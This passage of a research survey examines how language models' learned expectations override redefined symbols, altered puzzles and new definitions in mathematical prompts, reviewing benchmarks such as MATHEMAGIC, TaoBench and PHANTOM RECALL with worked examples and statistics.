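# When Learned Expectations Override the Argument: Language Models and Unfamiliar Mathematics

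## What a model expects, what counts as new mathematics, and what interference is

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting what comes next. They learn to do this by training on an enormous body of writing, including a great deal of mathematics. Training gives a model facts and methods, but also expectations, such as that a symbol has its usual meaning, that a famous puzzle has its famous answer, or that a statement textbooks call false is false. These expectations usually help, but when a text departs from them, the model sometimes answers the usual question instead of the one in the text. Interference is an error of this kind in which the model follows a learned expectation even though the text gives enough information to correct it.

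*When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from Boolean algebra, where every variable is either 1 (true) or 0 (false). Normally, A + B means "A or B", AB means "A and B", and A′ means "not A". The prompt redefined AB as A + B, then asked for a simpler form of AB + A′B. Under the usual rules the expression reduces to B. Under the new rule it becomes A + B + A′ + B, which always equals 1 because either A or A′ is 1. If the new rule is taken to cover only the pair AB, the answer is A + B. No reading of the prompt gives B. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both answered B, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 applied the new rule.

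This is thin evidence about how often such errors happen, since the test had 30 prompts and recorded one answer to each, and the three models got 80 to 90% of them right. It does show what the error looks like. The algebra is sound, but B is the correct answer to a different question from the one in the prompt.

### Prior and context

During training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment in a stretch of real text. Its internal numbers are then adjusted to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. After enough adjustments, the model assigns high probability to whatever is common in its training text. In this report, a model "expects" something when it assigns it a high probability. The model's prior is what it expects from training alone, before the text it is given affects its predictions.

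A prior can show up even in simple tasks. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) gave a small version of Meta's Llama 3 rows of identical letters and asked how many letters each contained. The row lengths were spread evenly from 1 to 100. The model did well on multiples of ten but scored zero on most other lengths, and many numbers never appeared among its answers. Round numbers are common in ordinary writing, and the model favoured them even when it had the letters to count.

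The context is everything the model receives for the current task, including the problem, any definitions and lemmas (smaller results that help to prove a larger one), and perhaps a proof to check. Each prediction depends on both the context and training, so a model can use a definition that did not appear in its training. Researchers usually study these two influences by giving models contexts that contradict what they learned in training. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of the statement "The capital of France is London" followed by a question about France. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, summarises studies in which models often ignore a context that conflicts with what they learned.

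How often this happens depends heavily on the model and the set-up. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single contradicting source about 94 to 100% of the time. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested models on 1,244 items in which the prompt briefly and explicitly gives a word a new meaning. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of items, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheaper model than GPT-6-astra, on 63.0%.

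Mathematical research usually involves new objects, private notation and long chains of conditions rather than a one-line redefinition, and a model's training data may contain little like it. Researchers call this difference between the training data and the material a model is given a distribution shift. Interference is one of several ways such a shift can cause errors.

### Five ways for mathematics to be new

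A proof is a chain of steps in which each step follows from definitions, assumptions or earlier results. To prove that two odd numbers always have an even sum, write them as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1; the sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is even. A conjecture is a general statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. A counterexample is a single case that shows a general statement to be false. Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that, among other things, at least five positive fifth powers are needed to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Lander and Parkin found four that do it:

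$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5$$

Anyone can check this by multiplying, whatever they believed about the conjecture beforehand.

The simplest kind of novelty is a familiar problem with a changed condition. In a well-known puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, but proving this takes some thought. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) changed the 13 to 15, so the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and all turn maroon. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) took the rabbit problem behind the Fibonacci numbers and made the first pair permanently infertile. A reasoning model (one trained to write out long working before it answers) dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, treated the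 infertility as temporary and returned to Fibonacci growth.

A familiar symbol can also receive a new meaning, as AB did above. In the best-known test of this, from *Inverse Scaling* (2023), models must give the first digit of π after it is redefined as 462. In *MATHEMAGIC*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) similarly change the rules of arithmetic and find that models revert to the standard ones.

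Another kind of new mathematics is an unpublished result inside a known theory, where the definitions are standard and only the theorem is new. Language models now prove important new theorems of this kind, so interference cannot be a general inability to do unfamiliar mathematics. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, reports on the second batch of First Proof, an independent test made of ten research problems with unpublished solutions. For seven of the ten problems, at least one of four AI systems produced an acceptable solution. *LemmaBench* (2026) draws its problems from recent preprints and adds the necessary definitions to each statement, to separate theorem proving from finding and reading the relevant parts of a long paper. This also removes some of the opportunities for a model to neglect information given in the paper.

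A result may be new in the sense that it contradicts the recorded status of a conjecture. Lander and Parkin's equation would be new in this way to a model trained only on writing from before 1966, since Euler's conjecture was unrefuted in all of that text. Researchers have hardly tested this case. Suitable results are rare, and each one soon enters the training text of later models, which then learn the refutation as the familiar answer.

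Finally, a text may build a whole theory on its own definitions. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to testing this with 150 exercises from a textbook by Terence Tao that constructs the number systems and basic notions of analysis from scratch. The exercises are written in Lean, a proof language in which a computer checks every step. The mathematics is standard undergraduate material, but the definitions differ from those in Mathlib, the Lean library on which specialised proving models mostly train. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes invented mathematical formalisms among 1,899 tasks that depend on new material in the prompt. Most of the 2025 models tested solved fewer than 15% of the tasks in that group.

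Most of the direct tests use changed puzzles or redefined symbols, largely because these are easy to generate and mark. It is uncertain how far their results carry over to research. O'Brien and colleagues restrict their findings to arithmetic and leave algebra, multi-step word problems and proofs to later work.

### The three conditions

An error counts as interference when all of the following hold:

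1. The context settles the matter. Someone who accepted its definitions and assumptions and reasoned correctly from them, with ordinary background knowledge, would reach the right answer.
2. The model gets it wrong.
3. The model would have got it right had its prior been neutral, that is, had training not made the familiar answer more probable than the correct one.

The last condition carries the claim about cause, and a little arithmetic makes it more precise. Zhang and colleagues mention one way to understand such errors, which is to treat the model as if it combined prior and evidence by Bayes' rule. For two competing answers, the rule reads

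$$\frac{P(\text{familiar}\mid\text{context})}{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{context})}=\frac{P(\text{familiar})}{P(\text{correct})}\times\frac{P(\text{context}\mid\text{familiar})}{P(\text{context}\mid\text{correct})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training favours the familiar answer by 1,000 to 1 and the model takes the context to favour the correct answer by 100 to 1. The familiar answer still wins, by 10 to 1. With a neutral prior of 1 to 1, the same context would favour the correct answer by 100 to 1. The strong prior is one fault here. The other is that the model gives the text too little weight, because a definition should rule out the familiar meaning, not just make it less likely.

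Researchers can compare a model's answer to one problem with its answer to a matched problem that needs the same reasoning but calls up no strong expectation. They need an indirect comparison like this because nobody can give a trained model a neutral prior and run it again.

### Errors that look similar

Some errors come from missing information. Wu and Xiao describe a distribution contract that defines "Trademarks" as the names in one exhibit and, in a separate clause, requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. When asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that is not on the list, a model that sees only the reporting clause answers yes, which is wrong under the full contract. The ordinary meaning of the word causes the mistake, but this is not interference, because nothing in the context could have corrected it. On questions built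 from an invented vocabulary, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 70% correctly without the definitions and 97% with them, so interference can explain at most the 3% it still got wrong.

Slips are another matter. When Malek and colleagues asked models to count words in a paragraph, accuracy tended to fall as the paragraphs and the list of words grew longer. They put this down partly to small chances of error that build up over many steps. A miscount of this sort does not pull toward any well-known answer. (Llama 3's preference for multiples of ten does, which is why the same kind of task can show either error.)

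Agreeing too readily with the user is the opposite of interference, because the model gives too much weight to something in the context, such as an opinion the user has voiced. *When Context Misleads* (2026) measures a related mistake. Its prompts show several examples that fit an artificial rule, then ask a question to which the ordinary rule applies. A model that carries over the artificial rule gets the answer wrong. Reducing interference by simply making models defer to the prompt would risk causing more mistakes of this kind.

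Reasonable doubt is the hardest behaviour to distinguish from interference, because the two can look identical from outside. The difference is whether the context defines something or only asserts it. If a text lets π stand for 462, then π means 462 throughout that text. But an assertion can be false, so a model that reads "the capital of France is London" and still answers Paris has made no mistake, unless the prompt asked it to suppose otherwise. In real prompts, this distinction can be unclear. One item in the test by Thota and colleagues described a NAND gate, a standard circuit component, as giving 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is how an AND gate behaves. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the description and used the standard table for NAND. Thota and colleagues count this as a failure only if the marking scheme requires the prompt's own definition, and a human engineer might well have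 suspected a misprint. Another item assumed that A + A′ = 0, which contradicts the rules of Boolean algebra. Two of the models rejected the premise and asked for the missing expression, and the markers rightly gave them credit.

Doubt is even more justified in research. Tao remarks that every mathematician with a public email address is familiar with the steady stream of supposed proofs of famous conjectures. A prior that makes a reader check such claims more slowly is useful. Doubt becomes interference only when the complete argument is available, the argument is sound, and the model rejects it because the conclusion is unfamiliar.

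### Signs that the prior is responsible

The most visible sign of interference is a wrong answer that matches the familiar one. If errors were random, B would be just one of many wrong answers to the Boolean question. Malek and colleagues made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious, and found that even reasoning models gave an answer close to the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time.

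Looking only at final answers can mislead in both directions. OpenAI's o1 model correctly answered yes to the altered chameleon puzzle, even though its reasoning was driven by the prior. Its working followed the impossibility proof for the original puzzle, failed to reach the expected contradiction, and concluded from this that the chameleons could all become the same colour. It missed the fact that two equal groups can pair off. On some altered problems, the familiar answer is also the right one. For example, 2 + 2 is still 4 under a rule that swaps addition and multiplication.

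A second sign is that accuracy recovers when a disguise removes the familiar wording. For 64 of the altered puzzles, Malek and colleagues wrote a further version with the same logic but a new story. The chameleons, for example, became supporters of three football clubs who change allegiance when they meet. All nine models did better on the disguised version, with gains ranging from 5 percentage points for OpenAI's o3 (75% to 80%) to 19 for GPT-4o (33% to 52%). This is the closest thing to a direct test of the third condition, because it shows that the models could do the reasoning and did it more often when the text no longer resembled a puzzle they knew. The systems date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the design is sound and anyone could repeat the test.

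Disguising familiar mathematics is a limited test, because familiar names often help. In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, Li (2026) took 68 elementary theorems about the natural numbers, written in Lean, and replaced names such as "add" with random strings. The reasoning models kept their accuracy but took longer. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost accuracy because the names had given them correct information. Partly scrambled names occasionally did more harm than fully random ones. Li suggests that half-recognisable names distract a model, which would be interference, but the effect was irregular. The theorems also still belonged to ordinary arithmetic, and Li notes that a stricter test would need entirely new axioms.

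The last sign is that the model performs the necessary step correctly and then gives an answer that contradicts it. Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3 to decode "jogjefm" by moving each letter back one place in the alphabet. The model correctly wrote out the letters i, n, f, i, d, e, l, but then gave the decoded word as "infield", replacing the correct answer with a more probable word.

### Three symptoms in mathematical work

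Interference can take three forms when a model reads new mathematics. The first is an invented counterexample, where the model declares a true result false and offers a case against it that does not work. For example, it might answer a theorem about finite collections with an infinite one. The second is a misplaced objection, where the model reports a gap or error at a correct step of a sound proof. Both are false rejections, meaning that the model judges something correct to be wrong. The third is neglected material, where the model passes over a definition, condition or lemma it was given and works with the usual one. It may raise no objection, and its answer may read well.

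The tests with altered puzzles and redefined symbols are almost entirely about neglected material, because they ask the model for an answer rather than asking it to judge whether a sound proof is correct.

Several fields study these problems, but they seldom use the same terms. Thota and colleagues use the term "semantic override", Malek and colleagues use "context corruption", and question-answering researchers use "knowledge conflicts", while people who build theorem provers tend to describe a failure to generalise. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) survey the wider subject in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* and call it fragmented. One result is that many studies show a model failing despite being given enough information, but few show that the prior was the cause.

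In *CL-bench*, Dou and colleagues tested one model without the supplied context, and it solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so the context mattered. They classify between 55% and 66% of each model's failures as cases where it ignored something in the context. But the contexts are up to about 65,000 tokens (words or word fragments) long, and a solution counts only if it meets all of a task's requirements, which average about 17. A model can overlook a detail in a document of that length even if it has no learned expectation that conflicts with that detail.

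*TaoBench* has a better control. Taylor and colleagues wrote each exercise twice, once with Tao's definitions and once with the standard ones from Mathlib, and the specialised provers solved about 26 percentage points fewer in Tao's version. The gap grew with the number of unfamiliar definitions. Success rates for the two versions were almost equal, at 67% and 68%, on exercises that needed none. On those that needed ten or more, the provers solved 6% with Tao's definitions and 53% with the standard ones. This may be strong evidence that the models kept relying on the library they had trained on, but it leaves the cause open.

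Besides familiar wording, the standard version gives the prover Mathlib's ready-made lemmas and automatic proof methods. In an exercise on running an induction backwards, one prover succeeded in 64 of 128 attempts with the standard definitions and in none with Tao's, where it first had to rebuild basic facts about addition and order. Even a person with no misleading habits would find Tao's version longer. To separate the effect of such habits from that of missing lemmas, someone would have to supply the same lemmas in both versions and see how much of the gap remained.

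## Tests with altered puzzles and redefined symbols

To test for interference, researchers take a problem that models usually get right and change it so that the usual answer becomes wrong. They try to keep the new version about as hard as the old one, then count reversions, the cases where a model gives the usual answer anyway.

One of the nine rules in MATHEMAGIC, the altered-arithmetic test by O'Brien and colleagues, makes a convenient example. It reverses the digits of each number before the addition and reverses the digits of the result afterwards. Under this rule, 123 + 10 becomes

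$$321 + 01 = 322 \;\longrightarrow\; 223$$

The correct answer is 223, while ordinary addition gives 133. A model that answers 322 is also wrong, but it followed the new rule except for the last step. Only 133 suggests that the model went back to ordinary arithmetic. The two rules give the same answer to some questions. For example, under the new rule 12 + 34 becomes 21 + 43 = 64, which reverses to 46, the ordinary sum. Researchers need to know how many of their questions have the same answer under both rules.

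Lower accuracy on an altered problem is the weakest evidence that a model is relying on learned expectations, because the altered problem may simply be harder, longer or badly worded. The evidence is stronger if the model gives the habitual answer more often than chance would explain, and stronger still if the test also includes a control problem that has no habitual answer.

### Early tests and falls in accuracy

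The first tests mostly measured accuracy. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2024), which O'Brien and colleagues build on, gave models familiar tasks under changed rules, stated the rules in the prompt, and found large drops in accuracy. One task was arithmetic in an unfamiliar base, such as base nine, where 7 + 5 is 13 (one nine and three ones) instead of the familiar 12. But converting to another base is extra work whatever a model expects. In MATHEMAGIC, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B scored only 43.6% on a change-of-base rule, even when the prompt named the base, but 99.6% on a rule that replaced one number with a cosine or similar value.

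Other early tests started from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school word problems. GSM1K (2024) consists of new questions in the same style, and models scored lower on it than on GSM8K. GSM-Symbolic (2024) generates versions of the old questions with different names and numbers, and scores varied from version to version. Both results suggest that models had memorised some of the originals, but the scores don't show which wrong answers the models gave.

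In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant sentences into GSM8K problems. For example, they added to a question about the profit on a house that the buyer runs 60 metres in each sprint. With twice as many irrelevant sentences as original ones, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 97.4% to 93.9%, and that of Google's small Gemma 2 2B fell from 63.5% to 12.0%. These errors are not reversions, because the misleading numbers come from the prompt. Sun and colleagues also tested problems with the question itself deleted, and models still gave the expected answer 20 to 40% of the time. They take this as a sign of memorisation. It may be, but anyone told what a man paid for a house, what he spent on repairs and how much its value rose can guess that the question is about profit.

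Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, kept the difficulty constant by changing only the small numbers in a problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, since Alice is also his sister. GPT-4 answered correctly nearly every time with one choice of numbers and almost never with another. Models had no such trouble with control questions about the same families, such as how many siblings Alice has. Reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better, but their accuracy still varied widely. Differences in difficulty cannot explain these swings, though it remains unclear whether any particular expectation caused them.

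Newer models' scores on these published puzzles would be hard to interpret. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on problems of this type, its accuracy rose from zero to a high level, so a newer model may score well only because the puzzle was in its training data. Fresh tests are more informative, and GPT-6-astra's near-perfect score on Wu and Xiao's redefined words suggests that the simplest redefined tasks are now easy for the strongest models.

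### Counting reversions in altered arithmetic

O'Brien and colleagues took short calculations from the worked solutions in GSM8K and applied their nine rules to them. Some rules are simple, such as adding a constant to every result. Others take several steps, such as exchanging two digits wherever they occur. The prompt either states the rule or provides up to 512 solved examples from which the model must infer it. The 11 models ranged from a very small version of Qwen2.5 to GPT-5.

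Ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer to 19.8% of the questions. With no stated rule and no examples, most models scored close to that figure, and none scored above 0.4% once the researchers removed those questions. These errors are not interference, because the context did not settle the answer. The researchers told the models that the notation had changed but not how.

A few examples may not be enough to identify the rule. If a prompt shows only that 3 + 2 = 10, the rule could be to double the sum or to add five to it. To allow for this, O'Brien and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash turn each model's stated reasoning into a short program, which they ran on all the examples in the prompt. When they counted every consistent rule as correct, GPT-5's score after one example rose by 59 percentage points. With 16 or more examples, the adjustment made almost no difference. An answer based on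 a symbol's usual meaning is therefore good evidence of interference from learned expectations only when the prompt contains many examples or states the rule.

Under those conditions, the better models did fairly well. GPT-5 reached 87.7% with 512 examples and 83.7% with a stated rule and no examples. Qwen2.5 72B reached 51.3% with the examples and 81.7% with the rule. Some of the larger open models, such as Qwen2.5 32B, still reverted to the ordinary answer at times, giving it more often than coincidence would explain.

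Falling back on ordinary arithmetic did not account for most errors, however. On questions where ordinary arithmetic is wrong, Qwen2.5 14B gave the ordinary answer 11.1% of the time with eight examples and 14.5% with 64, yet it got only 45% of all questions right with 64 examples. The researchers also tried a version in which every example followed a different rule, so there was nothing to learn. The model then gave the ordinary answer 21.0% of the time with eight examples and 44.5% with 64. It sensibly fell back on ordinary arithmetic much more when the examples were useless. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that models fail to learn a rule from examples mainly because they cannot work it out, rather than because they dismiss the examples as noise.

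As examples accumulated, Qwen2.5 72B reverted less often on most rules but made more failed attempts at the new rule. The exceptions were digit exchange and digit reversal, where it still reverted often after 512 examples. Another rule rotates the digits of each number. Rotation often changes nothing (52 rotated by two places is still 52), so the ordinary answer is correct 65% of the time, yet the model did worse when the prompt stated the rule. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that announcing a new rule made the model less likely to give an ordinary answer even where that answer was right.

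Extra training on mathematics did not help. With eight examples, the mathematical version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 25.3% and the general version 29.1%. The gap is small, but only the general version kept improving with more examples.

### Familiar symbols and unknown ones

The strongest evidence in MATHEMAGIC comes from a control experiment. In the main test, one rule swaps the operators' meanings, so that + might mean multiplication. In the control, a meaningless capital letter replaces the operator, so 5 + 4 becomes 5 A 4. The model must learn a similar mapping in both cases, but the letter has no arithmetical meaning to override.

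With 512 examples, Qwen2.5 72B scored 99.6% with letters and about 44% with exchanged operators. With eight examples, the scores were 96.4% and about 29%. The model could learn a new operation from examples, but far less reliably when the symbol already meant something else. This comes close to the comparison between a strong prior and a neutral one that is needed to show interference as defined.

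Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, made the same comparison with whole programs. They designed a small programming language based on C, put its complete formal rules in the prompt, and asked for the final value of every variable. In one version, common symbols swap meanings, so + means subtract and < means "greater than". A line that stores 10 + 3 in a variable therefore stores 7. In another version, characters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script replace the usual symbols and keywords. In a preliminary test, most of the 11 models could match a formal rule to its description in plain English almost every time, so the notation was not the obstacle.

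The table gives the percentage of 162 short programs for which a model got every final value right, using one of the study's two formal notations.

| Model | Usual symbols | Exchanged symbols | Unknown symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, writing out its working | 75 | 3 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 70B | 88 | 2 | 58 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
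| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |

Every model here except Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with exchanged symbols than with unknown ones. The unknown characters take up more tokens, which should make that version harder if anything, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap.

When Llama 3.3 wrote out its working, its score with the usual symbols rose from 29% to 75%, but its score with exchanged symbols stayed at 3 or 4%. The notation used for the rules also affected scores. QwQ 32B scored the same in both notations with the usual symbols, but with exchanged symbols it scored 71% in the notation used for the table and 7% in the other.

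These figures exaggerate how often a model misreads a symbol, because one mistake can spoil the final values. Suppose a program relies on exchanged symbols at 20 points and a model reads each one correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. It would read all 20 correctly only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

Gemini 2.5 Pro also did worse on longer programs, despite near-perfect results on short ones. On machine-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines and deeply nested loops and conditions, it scored 69% with the usual symbols, 49% with unknown ones and 26% with exchanged ones. GPT-6-astra's success with brief redefinitions therefore doesn't guarantee that it would follow an unfamiliar definition through a long argument.

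Some failures in the study came from the difficulty of keeping an exact record of every step, not from the symbols' old meanings. When Thimmaiah and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a complete list of the rules and variable values at every step, it got only 32% of the short programs right with the usual symbols under one notation, and 35% with exchanged symbols.

### Famous puzzles with changed answers

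Models solve the original versions of famous puzzles almost perfectly, so these puzzles are useful for finding reversions. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) contains 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Three people judged the commercial models' answers. OpenAI's o3 got 59.7% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

One variant offers a condemned man a choice of three rooms, filled with fire, armed men, or lions that have not eaten for three days. In the usual version, the lions starved to death long ago, so their room is safe. A model still gave the usual answer and justified it by wrongly claiming that after three days the lions would probably be dead or too weak to be dangerous.

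Other errors are harder to classify. In a well-known probability puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random. Only two of the eight possible combinations avoid a collision, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", which makes a collision impossible. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4. But the wording is strange, and a careful human reader might also have taken it to mean that the ants randomly pick *a* direction, as one of the models explicitly did.

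The marking can also be debatable. In another variant, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting its fur wet, and the official answer is that the dog is bald. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen river is another plausible explanation, but they mark only the official answer as correct. They rewrote 43 of the more open variants as closed questions to reduce such problems. Even so, o3's error rate of about 40% includes ordinary mistakes and errors caused by ambiguous wording, so it is at most a rough upper limit on how often the model reverted.

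Probability puzzles are useful here because anyone can calculate the answer. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) includes a reversed version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original problem, a car is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, and the host opens another that does not hide the car. The contestant should then switch, because the car is behind the remaining door with probability 2/3.

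In the new version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable "golden" sheep, which is the one the contestant wants. The host cannot tell the sheep apart and opens, at random, an unchosen door with a sheep behind it. It turns out to be the ordinary sheep. If the contestant's first choice was the golden sheep, the host had to show the ordinary one. If it was the car, the host did so half the time. If it was the ordinary sheep, the host could not have shown it. Therefore

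$$P(\text{first choice is golden}\mid\text{ordinary sheep shown})=\frac{\frac13\times1}{\frac13\times1+\frac13\times\frac12+\frac13\times0}=\frac23$$

The contestant should stay, but several models recommended switching, which is the right answer to the original problem. This is the kind of error that interference would cause, but one puzzle is not enough to estimate how often it occurs. With only three possible answers, a model guessing at random would also recommend switching a third of the time.

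Avena and colleagues tested eight recent models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without explicit reasoning. The models averaged 0.96 on 50 textbook exercises and 0.59 on 20 counterintuitive problems, where ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning scored highest, at 0.84. The two sets contain different problems, so the gap could be due to difficulty as much as to learned expectations.

A closer comparison tested models on classic paradoxes and on disguised versions with the same mathematical structure. Accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when the familiar wording was removed. Malek and colleagues saw accuracy rise when they disguised puzzles whose familiar answer was wrong. Recognising a puzzle seems to help models when the remembered answer is right and hurt them when it is wrong. The comparison using classic paradoxes is imperfect because some of the stronger models recognised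 them despite the disguise.

The same model can give too little weight to a problem's conditions and too much to a bad argument about it. When a prompt to these models included a wrong answer with a justification written by another model, accuracy fell by 34% on average relative to the original scores.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) links such errors to memorisation more directly. Its altered riddles look like the originals but contain no trick, so a literal answer is correct. Nine recent models looked for a trick in 82.7% of trials with genuine riddles and 49.7% of trials with altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to literal reasoning in the large majority of trials with altered riddles, but each of the other eight models looked for a trick in more than a third of them.

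The study also measured how well models had memorised each original riddle. Greater memorisation was associated with higher odds of solving the original (multiplied by 1.43) and lower odds of solving the altered version (multiplied by 0.76). Greater difficulty alone would not obviously explain why models failed more often on altered riddles whose originals they remembered better. This is a correlation, and the best-known riddles might happen to have more confusing altered versions, but it is better evidence than a difference in average scores.

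The habit need not come from a particular puzzle. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions in which an everyday rule of thumb fails because of an unstated physical fact. For example, walking is usually the sensible way to reach somewhere nearby, but not if the destination is a car wash and the car needs washing. Average accuracy on these questions was 40%. Ordinary background knowledge is enough to supply the missing fact, so a wrong answer can still count as interference.

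### Remembered answers and remembered methods

A model could revert because it remembers an answer or because it remembers a way of solving the problem. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, tried to separate the two with 158 edited problems in Chinese. In one, the model must say how many corners a square has after a change to one of its sides. The correct answer is four, but models may say five, the answer to the familiar puzzle about cutting off a corner.

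Ten reasoning models averaged 28.2% on the edited problems without help and 84.8% with the correct answer in the prompt. The researchers also gave five of the models worked solutions. Accuracy was 77.0% when the solution included the answer, 57.9% when a blank replaced the answer, and 46.5% when the researchers cut every sentence that revealed it. Wu and colleagues conclude that models' memory is tied more to answers than to solution templates.

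The experiment does not really support a conclusion about memory, because the answers came from the prompt, and models can be expected to do better when given the answer. A more useful follow-up combined material from the edited problem with material from the original. The five models averaged 56.6% when given the correct answer with the original problem's reasoning, and 41.4% when given the correct reasoning with the original answer. When both came from the original problem, accuracy fell to 8.1%, far below the score without help. In this setting, a misleading answer hurt accuracy more than misleading reasoning did, and the two together hurt it most. The follow-up does not show whether the same is true of answers and methods that a model remembers from training.

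Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REVERSEMATH*, counted how often models repeat the original answer after a problem has changed. Their method swaps the answer with one of the numbers in the question. If the original question is how many apples are in three boxes of four, the reversed question is how many are in each box when three equal boxes hold 12 apples. A model that answers 12 has repeated the original answer.

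Twenty open models tried the original and reversed versions of problems from six collections. Reversing the problems did not consistently make them harder. DeepSeek-R1 32B's score fell from 56.8% to 37.5% on one set of competition problems, while Gemma 3 12B's rose from 14.3% to 46.4% on another. Models of the same family tended to fail on the same reversed problems, which suggests that their shared training contributed to the failures, not just the problems' difficulty.

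Repeated answers were rare, ranging from 0.2% on the newest collection to 2.9% on MATH-500, an older set of competition-style problems, and 5.7% on a mechanically reversed version of GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues note that older collections generally had higher rates, as they would if models had memorised them. The highest rate has a simpler explanation than memorisation, because the mechanical version often leaves the original question in the prompt next to the new one, and a model that gives the old answer may be answering the first question. When the researchers rewrote the GSM8K problems naturally, the rate was 1.4%, slightly below the 1.8% for GSM-Symbolic, which changes names and numbers but doesn't reverse the problems.

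In one case, the original answer was 20 and the answer to the reversed problem was −1. The model correctly calculated that 100 − 101 = −1, but then wrote that a number of feet cannot be negative. It replaced the calculation with 100 − |−1| and gave the result as 20, although that expression equals 99. Questioning a negative number of feet is reasonable, but nothing in the arithmetic leads to 20. As in Llama 3's decoding error, the model reached the right result and then replaced it.

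Even here, it is unclear where the 20 came from. A reversed problem includes the original answer among its given facts, so the model could have taken the number from the prompt. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence for memorisation suggestive but not conclusive, and say that confirming it would require access to the training data.

*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) uses 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from sample translations. After the researchers deleted some of the samples, three frontier models gave answers that could not have come from the remaining text. The models may have memorised the published solutions or filled the gaps with patterns from better-known languages. The paper leaves this question open and suggests new puzzles in extinct languages as one way to answer it. If a deletion leaves a puzzle without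 a determinate answer, a wrong response to that puzzle does not count as interference.

### Invented definitions and axioms

Exchanged operators and altered riddles are very different from research mathematics. Tests in proof languages come closer, because a computer can check whether a proof follows from the definitions supplied. Li's test with scrambled names used a closed theory, meaning that a proof could use only the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems in the prompt, together with a limited set of proof commands. The whole theory fit in the prompt, so a model never had to search a large library for a missing result. But a model that recognized the arithmetic despite the scrambled names could still use what it already knew about arithmetic.

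Taylor and colleagues changed the actual definitions. They attribute the provers' lower scores with Tao's constructions more to sensitivity to new formulations than to greater difficulty, based partly on a manual review of the results. Researchers could check this by adapting the programming tests. They could give a prover the same unfamiliar construction twice, once with familiar names such as "natural number" and "addition" and once with invented names, with the same lemmas available both times. If the prover did better with the invented names, the familiar ones would be causing it to recall the wrong definitions. If it did equally badly with both, the missing lemmas or the longer proofs would be the more likely cause.

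## Why a learned answer can outweigh the text

Tests with exchanged symbols and disguised puzzles show that learned expectations cause some errors, but not how. There are four main explanations. A model may favour an answer simply because it is a common piece of text. Associations stored in the network may outweigh the prompt. Training on standard problems may leave habits that persist when a problem has an unusual condition. Marking schemes that give no credit for "I don't know" may train models to present guesses as confident answers.

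A single wrong answer could have more than one of these causes, because competition inside the network happens while the model is answering, whereas habits and guessing come from its training.

### Common answers and rare ones

The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule multiplied odds. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes it easier to see how prior and context balance. The log-odds of an answer are the natural logarithm of the odds in its favour. Zero means an even chance, and a negative number means that the competing answer is more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the prior favours the familiar answer by 4 units and the context favours the right one by 3. The right answer then has log-odds of 3 − 4 = −1, and its probability is

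$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(3-4)}}=\frac{1}{1+e}\approx 0.27$$

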